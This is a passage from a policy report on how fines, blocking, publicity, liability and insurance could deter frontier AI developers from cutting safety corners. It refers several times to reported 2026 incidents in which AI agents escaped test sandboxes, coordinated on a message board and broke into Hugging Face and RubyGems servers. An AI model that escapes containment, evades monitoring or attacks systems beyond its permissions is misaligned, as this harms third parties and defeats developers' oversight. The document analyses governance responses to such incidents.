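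*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, lets California's attorney general seek a fine from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks or compliance, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework. The amount depends on how severe the violation was.

The EU penalises a longer list of violations. Under *Article 101*, the part of the EU's AI Act on fines for general-purpose models, the European Commission can also fine a developer that gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or ignores a request to fix a problem. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, then weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the violation and take account of any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court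 of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### When a fine exceeds the gain

Suppose a developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue can gain $300 million by skipping four weeks of tests and releasing a model early. These figures are invented, but the gain is plausible because it equals about a tenth of the developer's revenue over four weeks.

A $1 million fine wouldn't deter this developer even if it were certain, because the shortcut would still leave a profit of $299 million. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, so the shortcut would lose money on average if the chance of that fine exceeded one in four.

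This table gives the chance of a fine above which the same developer would lose money by cutting corners:

| Gain from the shortcut | $1 million fine | $3 million fine | $400 million fine (1% of revenue) | $1.2 billion fine (3% of revenue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 50% | 17% | 0.13% | 0.04% |
| $30 million | Never | Never | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| $300 million | Never | Never | 75% | 25% |
| $600 million | Never | Never | Never | 50% |
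| $1.5 billion | Never | Never | Never | Never |

The state fines can still deter failures that gain a developer little, such as publishing a required report late. They can't deter a valuable early release, because the fine is too small even when detection is certain. California's limit applies to each violation, so a court might count every skipped test separately. But the attorney general would have to prove more than 300 violations to offset a $300 million gain, and more than 1,200 to offset it on average if there were only a one-in-four chance of bringing a successful case.

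The EU's threshold of 25% is optimistic. The Commission may impose much less than the maximum fine, and a 1% fine would deter careless developers only if they had a 75% chance of being fined. The Commission may also fine careful developers by mistake. If they had a 5% chance of receiving the maximum fine, the chance for careless developers would have to exceed 30%.

Delay also weakens the threat. If the company can earn 10% a year on its money, a $1.2 billion fine three years from now is equivalent to paying about $900 million today, and the necessary chance of being fined rises to one in three. Growth can strengthen the threat, because the maximum fine depends on revenue in the preceding financial year. In EU competition cases, that means the year before the decision. If the Commission follows that practice and the developer's revenue has doubled by then, the maximum fine doubles as well.

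If the Commission caught only one careless developer in ten, the fine in this example would have to exceed $3 billion, or 7.5% of revenue, which the AI Act doesn't allow. Legislators who want fines to deter shortcuts therefore have to raise the maximum fine, the chance of detection or both. In the three states, they would have to raise the maximum fine first.

### Blocking, repairing and naming

Overseers can penalise shortcuts in other ways. Whether a developer believes the threat of a penalty depends partly on how many customers would suffer if the overseer imposed it.

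| Sanction | Who can use it now | When the threat is credible | When it is hard to carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a release | The Commission | The model has no customers yet | Rivals already offer something equally risky |
| Withdrawing or recalling a model | The Commission | Customers can return to an older model or switch to a rival | Many businesses depend on the model, or people have downloaded its weights |
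| Ordering a repair | The Commission, or a US court | At almost any time, because customers keep the service | The overseer can't tell whether the repair worked |
| Publicity | Any overseer that is free to publish | Customers, staff or investors learn something new and can act on it | Everyone already knows, or no safer product exists |
| Personal liability | Rarely available under the new AI laws | A named executive signed a specific false statement | Many people each made a small part of the decision |

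Under the European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence of a violation and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.

The threat of withdrawing a model is much weaker once it is in wide use. If a hospital has built its appointment system around a model, a sudden withdrawal would harm patients who had nothing to do with the developer's shortcut. Developers know that an overseer will hesitate to cause that harm. An overseer can make the threat more believable by narrowing it, for example by barring new customers, switching off the model's ability to act on the internet, or leaving an older version available. None of these works for a model whose weights are public.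 A developer can't recall copies that other people hold, so the overseer has to act before release.

An overseer can also penalise a shortcut by delaying the developer's next release, and the time gained from a shortcut is easier to measure than the money a lead is worth. If the overseer catches one in four developers who skip four weeks of tests, a delay of more than 16 weeks would outweigh the expected benefit, provided that a week's delay costs the developer about as much as a week's lead earns. Current law doesn't provide for delay as a punishment. The Commission could keep a model off the market until the developer reduced the model's risks, but it would have to justify the delay by the danger or the violation, and could not simply set it at a multiple of the weeks saved.

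Orders to fix a problem suit products that many people rely on, because the service continues while the developer repairs it. California is seeking court-ordered changes in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, and New York's courts will be able to issue injunctions under the RAISE Act. An order also makes the next violation easier to punish. Facebook agreed to a privacy order with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2012. In 2019, after the FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the order, the company agreed to pay $5 billion, which was about 9% of its revenue for the previous year and three times the percentage the AI Act allows.

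The same settlement required Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify every quarter that the company was complying with its privacy programme, and made him personally liable to civil and criminal penalties if he certified falsely. The new AI laws fine companies, but requiring executives to sign would give them a personal reason to make sure the company complies. Certification works best for narrow statements such as "the monitor was running on these dates". Few people could honestly certify that a frontier model is safe, and anyone willing to do so might be reckless.

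### What inspections and press releases achieved

There is no comparable evidence yet on penalties for AI developers, but economists have studied penalties for unsafe workplaces in some detail. California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by Levine, Toffel and Johnson, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't.

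Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Because the agency chose the workplaces at random, these differences are unlikely to be due to how careful the firms already were. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

The study can't show how much of the improvement came from fines, because inspectors also order repairs and point out hazards that some managers may not have known about. It also leaves out any effect on firms that feared an inspection but didn't receive one. For AI, the most useful result may be that ordinary inspections improved safety without measurably harming the businesses. Researchers would struggle to repeat the study with frontier developers, since there are few of them and the worst outcomes are too rare to measure statistically.

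Publicity may influence more workplaces than an inspection does. From 2009, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued press releases about workplaces whose fines reached a certain level, usually $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compares what happened afterwards around workplaces fined just above the cutoff and around those fined just below it. The two groups were much alike, except that OSHA was far more likely to publicise violations at workplaces above the cutoff.

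After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much. The evidence suggested that employers wanted to avoid a costly reaction from their workers. A press release costs very little, so publicity seems unusually good value for an overseer with a small budget.

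The result probably overstates what press releases could do to frontier developers. A local factory's violations might otherwise have gone unnoticed, whereas journalists around the world covered OpenAI's summer incidents without a regulator's help. An overseer would add more by publishing facts that only it can obtain, such as which developer's monitors failed most often under the same test. Developers may reasonably worry about how staff would react to such a comparison, because skilled researchers can move between a small number of companies.

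*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, examines when bad publicity could work as a sanction against AI companies. In its model, developers choose whether to pay for safety, and users choose whether to adopt their products. Users can also pay to consult media reports on which developers are safe, though these may be wrong. Over time, both groups copy whichever strategies earn the most.

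Safe development spreads in some versions of the model, but not when media reports are too unreliable, consulting them costs users too much, or safety is too expensive. As a simplified example of why accuracy matters, suppose half of a developer's customers follow the news and leave if they read that its product is unsafe. If reports are right 80% of the time, an unsafe developer loses 40% of its customers on average and a safe one loses 10%. If reports are right only half the time, both lose 25%, so publicity gives neither a reason to spend money on safety.

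The model also assumes that users care about the danger. That is reasonable when a chatbot gives its user bad medical advice, but less so when an agent breaks into someone else's servers. An OpenAI customer might read about the Hugging Face break-in, believe the report and keep using the product because another company bore the damage. Publicity is therefore useful alongside fines when customers are harmed, but it is a weak substitute for fines when the victims are strangers.

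### The first test of the EU's powers

The Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic are the first test of whether the largest fines in the new laws are a real threat. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before then as very cooperative. Developers of the most capable models had to answer extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce severe risks.

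These early requests went to several companies, which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, did not name when she announced the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The article reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific advisers in October that the security questions included whether developers ran models in environments the models could not break out of.

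By 9 October the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks by their own systems, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

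On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal cases against both companies and could open them that month, though the decision might be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. More than four months after the first of these incidents became public, the Commission had not accused either company of breaking the law.

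If the Commission opens a case, it has to follow these steps before it can impose a fine:

1. It sends the developer its preliminary findings.
2. It gives the developer access to the evidence, with protections for other companies' secrets.
3. It allows at least 21 days for a written reply.
4. It decides whether to impose a fine, which the developer can then challenge in court.

The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and any step it takes in the investigation interrupts that period, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can also end a case without a fine by accepting a developer's promises to improve and making them binding, and it can reopen the case if the developer breaks them. This may be more likely than a fine in a first case on uncertain legal ground.

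#### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The legal basis is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the exemption clearly covers the summer incidents and that the Act's drafters never foresaw agents escaping during tests. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one the developer had put into service.

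A Commission official, speaking anonymously, disagreed, accepting that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but arguing that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny, which summarised both positions from Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

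The Act's wording gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. The word "development" suggests that what happens before release counts. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exemption also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. But a developer could answer that a real-world test is one it chose to run outside the laboratory, whereas OpenAI had meant to keep its agents offline.

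The Commission has a simpler argument against OpenAI, which is that one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was already on the market, so the case need not depend entirely on unreleased models. But the break-in happened in July, a few weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine anyone, and OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't use that power to punish earlier conduct. The Commission might avoid that objection by focusing on anything OpenAI failed to correct after 2 August, or on any misleading answers to its questions.

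Even if the official's theory prevailed, the Act would reach a test only after an agent escaped and affected the EU, so a developer with a dangerously weak sandbox would face no fine until then. Suppose one weak sandbox in twenty leads to such an escape. A $1.2 billion fine that always followed an escape would then cost a careless developer $60 million on average, a fifth of the $300 million gain in the earlier example. To deter weak containment, the Commission would need to penalise it whether or not an agent escapes, but its legal case is weakest when none has.

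In an open letter that Uuk describes, three European non-profit groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the AI Act's heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for more capacity to verify those declarations. This second request may matter more, because the fines the Act already permits are large enough to deter many shortcuts only if developers expect the Commission to catch them.

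### The case against heavy penalties

Heavy penalties can give developers another reason to hide their mistakes. As with a safe harbour, the overseer can counter this by penalising a shortcut less if the company reports it. Economists call this marginal deterrence. The overseer punishes lesser acts below the maximum so that a worse act, such as hiding a shortcut, always brings a heavier punishment.

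Suppose the Commission always fined the developer in the earlier example $400 million for a shortcut it reported promptly and $1.2 billion for a hidden one that was discovered. Reporting would cost less on average than hiding whenever the chance of discovery exceeded one in three. The discount wouldn't make the shortcut more attractive, provided the lower fine stayed above the $300 million gain. A developer that planned to report would lose $100 million overall, and one that planned to stay silent would still lose money on average if the chance of discovery exceeded one in four, as it would without the discount.

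Concealment is therefore a reason to fine honest companies less than dishonest ones, but not to set low fines for everyone. A low maximum fine limits how large that discount can be. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, both for breaking a framework and for failing to report an incident. An overseer could halve the first fine for companies that come forward, but saving $500,000 is unlikely to influence a company that fears a lawsuit, bad press and a long investigation.

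Another objection is that fear of fines produces defensive paperwork. A developer may hire lawyers to write longer, vaguer reports, and its engineers may stop putting their doubts in writing because a prosecutor could later quote them. Both habits make a company look more careful while leaving its managers less informed. Fines may also weaken people's moral reasons for taking care.

Overseers can limit this damage through what they choose to punish. The AI Act's requirement of intention or negligence should protect a company that took reasonable precautions and was unlucky. The Commission could go further by counting an engineer's written warning in the company's favour if managers acted on it, and against the company only if they ignored it. It could also reserve its largest fines for failures it can measure, such as a monitor that was switched off, because a developer can't fix those with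 a better-written report. Some defensive paperwork would remain, especially where standards are vague, because a company that can't tell what the law requires will document everything.

Heavy fines could also drive out smaller companies, which can't absorb a large loss or keep a team of lawyers, but this is a weak objection to the US state laws. SB 53's stricter duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue. For the $40 billion developer it is 0.0025%, so a fixed limit weighs 80 times more heavily on the smallest company it covers.

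The EU has the opposite problem with small companies, because its maximum fine can be too large for them. The limit is 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with revenue below €500 million. For a company with €50 million in revenue, that equals 30% of revenue. The EU's basic rules on general-purpose models cover models well below the frontier, so some start-ups could face that limit. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, which should prevent the worst results. But a small company has to plan for what the law allows, and its investors may not trust the Commission to show restraint. Legislators could fix this by using only the percentage for smaller companies, while keeping or raising it for the largest.

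Finally, a developer might respond to heavy fines by releasing its models late in Europe or withholding them. The threat to leave is less convincing from a company with many European customers. If the $40 billion developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, it would give up $8 billion in sales every year to avoid a possible $1.2 billion fine. A delayed release is more plausible because it costs much less. If the company used the delay to finish its tests, European customers would get the model later, but the fine would have had the effect its drafters wanted.

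## Using liability and insurance to put a price on carelessness

A regulator's fines are capped in advance, but damages in a lawsuit grow with the harm a developer causes. The people harmed can also sue without waiting for a regulator to act.

### How a negligence claim rewards care

Someone who sues for negligence in the US generally has to prove four things: the developer owed them a duty of care, it failed to take reasonable care, that failure caused the harm, and the harm is of a kind the law compensates. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI follows this pattern. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) argues that OpenAI had a duty to take reasonable precautions with ChatGPT, that it broke this duty by designing an unsafe product, testing it too little and failing to warn users, and that the resulting harm was foreseeable.

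Judges often explain reasonable care by comparing costs. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent if a precaution costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose better containment costs a developer $2 million and cuts the chance of a break-in from 10% to 1%, and that a break-in does $50 million of damage. The precaution prevents $4.5 million of expected harm, so skipping it is negligent. A developer that skips it saves $2 million but can expect to pay $5 million in damages, while one that buys it owes no damages even if a break-in happens anyway.

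It is hard to know what a court will consider reasonable for a technology this new. US courts look at customs and standards, but *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) stresses that common practice doesn't settle what is reasonable. It cites a 1932 ruling against the owners of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, a developer can't excuse five days of safety testing just by showing that its rivals also allow five.

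Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, already carry some legal weight because a court can use them to judge what was reasonable. A developer's own safety framework can serve the same purpose, since it shows which risks the company knew about and which precautions it thought feasible. Breaking an internal rule doesn't prove negligence, but a jury may count it against the company.

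Precise promises in a developer's framework give victims more evidence and prosecutors more to enforce under SB 53. But a vague framework protects the developer less in a negligence case than under SB 53, because the court can find that the developer should have done more than it promised.

Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. The relevant logs and emails belong to the developer, and a victim may not know which company's model was involved. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. If an escaped agent shut down a payment network, thousands of shops might lose a day's sales and have no claim.

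### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. In the containment example, a careful developer would spend $2 million on the precaution and expect to pay $0.5 million in damages, for a total of $2.5 million. A careless one would still expect to pay $5 million, so care remains cheaper.

Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide which precautions were reasonable. This helps with AI because a developer may know of a useful safeguard that no judge or outside expert has thought of. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to run fewer dangerous tests, since each one adds to the damages it can expect to pay. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing for accidents that still happen, however many tests it runs. But strict liability also makes careful developers pay for accidents they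 could not reasonably have prevented, which may discourage some valuable work.

US law applies strict liability to defective products, but proving that a design is defective often depends on whether it was reasonable. Florida, for example, argues that OpenAI could have chosen safer designs and that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits. If a model attacked a company's servers during testing, the developer would not yet have sold that model to anybody. To claim strict liability, the company would have to persuade a court to treat the testing as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that traditionally covers work such as blasting.

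### When the harm is larger than the company

Both kinds of liability deter carelessness less when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion (Florida's complaint values OpenAI at $850 billion) and its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in harm. A $3 billion precaution would remove that risk.

| | Society as a whole | The developer |
|---|---|---|
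| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $5 trillion | At most $1 trillion |
| Expected loss without the precaution | $5 billion | At most $1 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Result of buying it | Gains $2 billion | Loses at least $2 billion |

The developer won't buy the precaution, even if it is certain that a court would find it negligent and award the full $5 trillion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. The true incentive is probably weaker than the one in the table, because the developer might win in court. A catastrophe of that size might also destroy the company even if nobody sued, in which case liability would add nothing to its owners' losses.

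Compulsory insurance can raise the amount at stake, but not to $5 trillion. US property and casualty insurers together hold roughly $1 trillion in surplus to cover every kind of disaster. The nuclear industry has a similar gap. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators jointly guarantee about $16 billion per accident, which is also the cap on their liability. Kierans and colleagues point out that this cap does not limit the damage an accident can do.

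Courts could also make a company pay more for smaller accidents that it can afford. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages when an accident reveals a risk of a much worse one. In the example, liability does not cover $4 billion of the expected harm. If the same carelessness had a one-in-ten chance of causing a $50 million break-in, a court could make up the difference by adding $40 billion to the damages for the break-in.

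However, the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. A court that followed this guidance would add no more than $450 million, about 1% of what the calculation requires. Lawsuits can therefore make developers take more care over break-ins and faulty products, but preventing a catastrophe depends mainly on standards and inspections that apply before any harm occurs.

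### What courts have decided so far

No court is publicly known to have ruled on whether a frontier developer was negligent in any of the main cases:

| Case | Main claims | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (June 2026) | Consumer protection, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance | The state requested a temporary injunction in September |
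| Three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University | Defective product, among others | OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss them |
| Families' suits over suicides (from November 2025) | Wrongful death and product liability | A California state court is handling them together |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology against OpenAI (September 2026) | Unfair competition, based partly on California's hacking law | No known ruling |
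| California against OpenAI (November 2026) | Unfair competition, public nuisance | No known ruling |

Florida's suit has ten counts and seeks damages, civil penalties and permanent restrictions on how OpenAI operates. The penalties could reach $10,000 for each wilful violation of the state's consumer law. The complaint says millions of Floridians use ChatGPT, so the total could far exceed the $1 million limit in SB 53, depending on how the court counts violations. The state also wants to hold Altman personally liable, and a fine on the company alone might not deter an executive.

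*Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports the only known ruling so far in Florida's case against OpenAI, in which a federal judge returned the case to state court. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 September the state asked for a temporary order against developing new models without independent guardrails. The original complaint was about harm to ChatGPT's users, but the new request also cites the attacks on Hugging Face and RubyGems. The state argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such limits and asked the government "to tie them to the mast". A judge may still hesitate to halt research over incidents that the original complaint didn't cover.

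The shooting cases test whether a developer must pay when someone else commits the crime. OpenAI argues that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't legally a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A victim's widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company, Law360 reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Kierans and colleagues think the nuclear industry offers a useful precedent because its operators remain liable for harm that outsiders cause if poor security made it possible.

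An earlier case gives the families some encouragement. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had been careless. Settlements like this compensate families but give other developers little guidance on what reasonable care requires.

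The California cases may take longer. Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes one that concerns a 17-year-old, whose father sued in November 2025. Another, *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, alleges that an upgrade to ChatGPT caused the illness and suicide of a 23-year-old, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

### Does hacking law apply to a developer whose agents break in?

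Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff over the July break-in, but it has not sued. A non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). He may have meant that a company that hosts AI models has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer. If so, other victims in the industry may also decide not to sue, and liability will deter developers less than one would expect from the law alone.

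LASST wants an injunction rather than damages. It relies on a California law against accessing a computer, or causing someone to access it, "knowingly and without permission". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Since January 2026, another California law has barred developers from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI knew about the access. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) explains that the group alleges employees or officers knew or were wilfully blind. The group points to OpenAI's decisions to switch off cyber guardrails and give agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended.

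The difference between knowledge and carelessness could decide the case. OpenAI says its leaders didn't know about the agents' message board when the company restarted its tests in July. In a negligence case, a court would ask whether they should have known, but under the hacking law, LASST has to show that they knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

LASST must also show that the break-in injured LASST itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing officials and the public. This argument has some precedent, because California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in a 2023 case brought by a doctors' association against the insurer Aetna.

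Federal prosecutors would face a similar problem with intent. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, generally requires intentional access without authorisation. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that some legal experts see an extremely high burden for any criminal case, because the agents acted autonomously and there is no evidence that developers designed them to hack other networks. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, argued for holding developers responsible anyway, just as someone who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, even without wanting it to hurt anyone.

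That argument supports liability for negligence, however, and the federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), is poorly suited to it. The Act lets some victims sue for damages but rules out claims over negligent software design. In October, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported that nobody had filed criminal charges over the break-ins. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed extending the Act to "AI agent operators".

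Such a law would deter weak containment best if it punished reckless testing without requiring proof that anyone intended a break-in. But if it made developers criminally liable for every escape, careful ones would have a strong reason to hide their accidents.

### How an insurer could reward care

A developer that expects lawsuits may buy insurance, which replaces a rare and uncertain loss with a yearly premium. Suppose a policy covers $500 million in damages, and the yearly chance of needing the full amount is 2% for a careless developer and 0.5% for a careful one. Their premiums should be $10 million and $2.5 million, before adding the insurer's costs and profit. The careful developer saves $7.5 million every year, without waiting for an accident or a court ruling.

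The insurer can offer careful developers this discount only if it can tell them apart from careless ones. If it can't, and half its customers are careless, it has to charge everyone $6.25 million. Being careful then doesn't lower a developer's premium, and insurance makes matters worse by paying for careless developers' accidents. Careful developers may also decide that the cover isn't worth the price, which leaves the insurer with riskier customers.

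An insurer needs data on past losses and on each customer's current practices to set accurate prices. Car insurers can learn from millions of accidents, but there are few frontier AI developers, their models change every few months, and their worst accidents have not yet happened. Data on near misses could fill some of the gap if developers shared it. Insurers may also face many losses at once, because a flaw in one widely used model could harm thousands of policyholders on the same day.

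An insurer can inspect a company's current practices before offering cover. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American firm founded in 1866, built its business on inspecting the boilers it insured. An AI insurer could similarly review containment logs, stage escape attempts and make cover conditional on a working monitor. It could also require the developer to pay the first $50 million of any loss, so that the developer still has a direct reason to prevent one.

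Policy conditions also discourage false answers. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, a second check on people logging in. The customer agreed to give up the policy. A developer that hid a string of escapes from its insurer could likewise be left without cover when it needed to claim.

### What insurers offer and exclude

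Insurers have so far been more willing to cover companies that use AI than to cover those that build the most capable models. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The AI Underwriting Company launched the same year with a plan closer to private regulation, combining a safety standard for AI agents, audits against it and insurance for those that pass.

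Other insurers moved to exclude AI. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy that rules out almost any claim arising from the use or development of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An insurer that adds them to a general liability policy no longer covers certain injuries or damage caused by generative AI.

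The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is 0.006% of the $5 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. A company that insures itself this way still has a reason to avoid accidents, but no insurer inspects it.

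An insurer that excludes AI altogether treats careful and careless companies alike, so it gives neither a reason to improve. Exclusions may still help by making customers ask harder questions before they buy an AI product.

### Can insurers act as private regulators?

Legal scholars disagree about how much insurers improve safety in practice. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can sometimes regulate better than the government can. Because insurers pay when something goes wrong, they have a reason to collect good data, price risk accurately and advise customers on prevention. Competition also discourages them from demanding useless precautions, because customers would leave.

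Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, think the case for regulation by insurance is often overstated. If an insurer pays for safety research, its rivals may copy the results. It can also protect itself more cheaply by raising prices, limiting cover or excluding a risk, as several insurers have done with AI, but none of these measures makes the insured company safer.

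Evidence from other industries supports both views. For *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the market for insurance against shareholder lawsuits and found that insurers did little to monitor the companies they covered. Cyber insurers, however, began to require multi-factor authentication after ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020. They had plenty of recent claims by then, and the precaution was easy to specify and check.

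The US nuclear industry is a more encouraging example for rare disasters. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators founded a body to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer used the body's ratings to help set premiums. Each operator had a stake in the others' safety, partly because all of them must contribute if one has a serious accident. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that insurers and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they govern risk beyond what the law requires.

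Frontier developers might build something similar if the law required them to share the cost of a large accident. Insurance is voluntary today, so an insurer that asks awkward questions can lose the customer to one that doesn't, and a developer can also go without cover. Insurance is more likely to improve safety where it is compulsory and a regulator sets minimum conditions for it.

### Should certified developers be shielded from lawsuits?

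Some proposals would protect developers from liability if they meet an approved standard. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, who would then have some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Kierans and colleagues suggest federal certification tied to liability caps, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. They hope this would persuade developers to adopt rigorous standards voluntarily where a compulsory scheme couldn't pass.

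Juries may judge a decision harshly once they have seen the damage, so even a company that takes sensible precautions may fear an enormous award. Protecting developers that meet set requirements from such misjudgements would let careful developers know in advance what they had to do. This protection could be worth far more to them than a slightly cheaper premium, and it would cost the government little.

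But a weak certificate can remove an incentive that already works. Suppose a developer can either spend $100 million on safety or face $300 million in expected damages. It spends the $100 million. Now suppose a certificate would give it full immunity in return for $10 million worth of documents, which lower the expected harm only to $280 million. The developer gets the certificate and saves $90 million, while victims bear the $280 million and are less safe than they would have been without the certificate.

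Private certifiers could issue weak certificates if developers choose and pay them, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors. If certification shields developers from liability, fewer people would discover that a certificate was weak, because lawsuits would no longer uncover the evidence. A developer with no liability also has little need for insurance, which removes the insurer's reason to inspect it.

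The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025, would shield AI developers from many lawsuits over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors use their products. In return, developers would have to do little more than publish information about how a model works and what it is designed to do. That information helps a doctor choose a tool, but it doesn't show that the tool is safe.

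Legislators could reduce the danger by offering a presumption of reasonable care instead of immunity. A victim could overcome that presumption by proving that the developer knew about a serious flaw, lied to the certifier or changed the model after certification. Legislators could also set any cap on damages above the amount of insurance the developer must carry, so that the developer still has something to lose. They could also make the certifier pay part of any loss caused by a failure it should have caught. A certifier that might owe $50 million for a careless approval has good reason not to give one, even when the developer pays its fees.

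## Rewarding developers that take care

Fines and lawsuits make shortcuts more expensive. An overseer can also make care more profitable by giving careful developers something that careless ones don't get. Safe harbours for reporting, liability shields and cheaper insurance can all work this way, and overseers have at least six other rewards to offer:

| Reward | Who pays? | What proof would a developer need? | How could a careless developer get it? |
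|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter supervision | The public, which bears the risk of anything the overseer misses | In the EU, a signature on the Code of Practice and evidence of keeping to it | Sign, and keep tidy documents |
| Faster review | The overseer, which needs more staff, or other applicants, who wait longer | A good record of compliance | Have a clean record because nobody looked |
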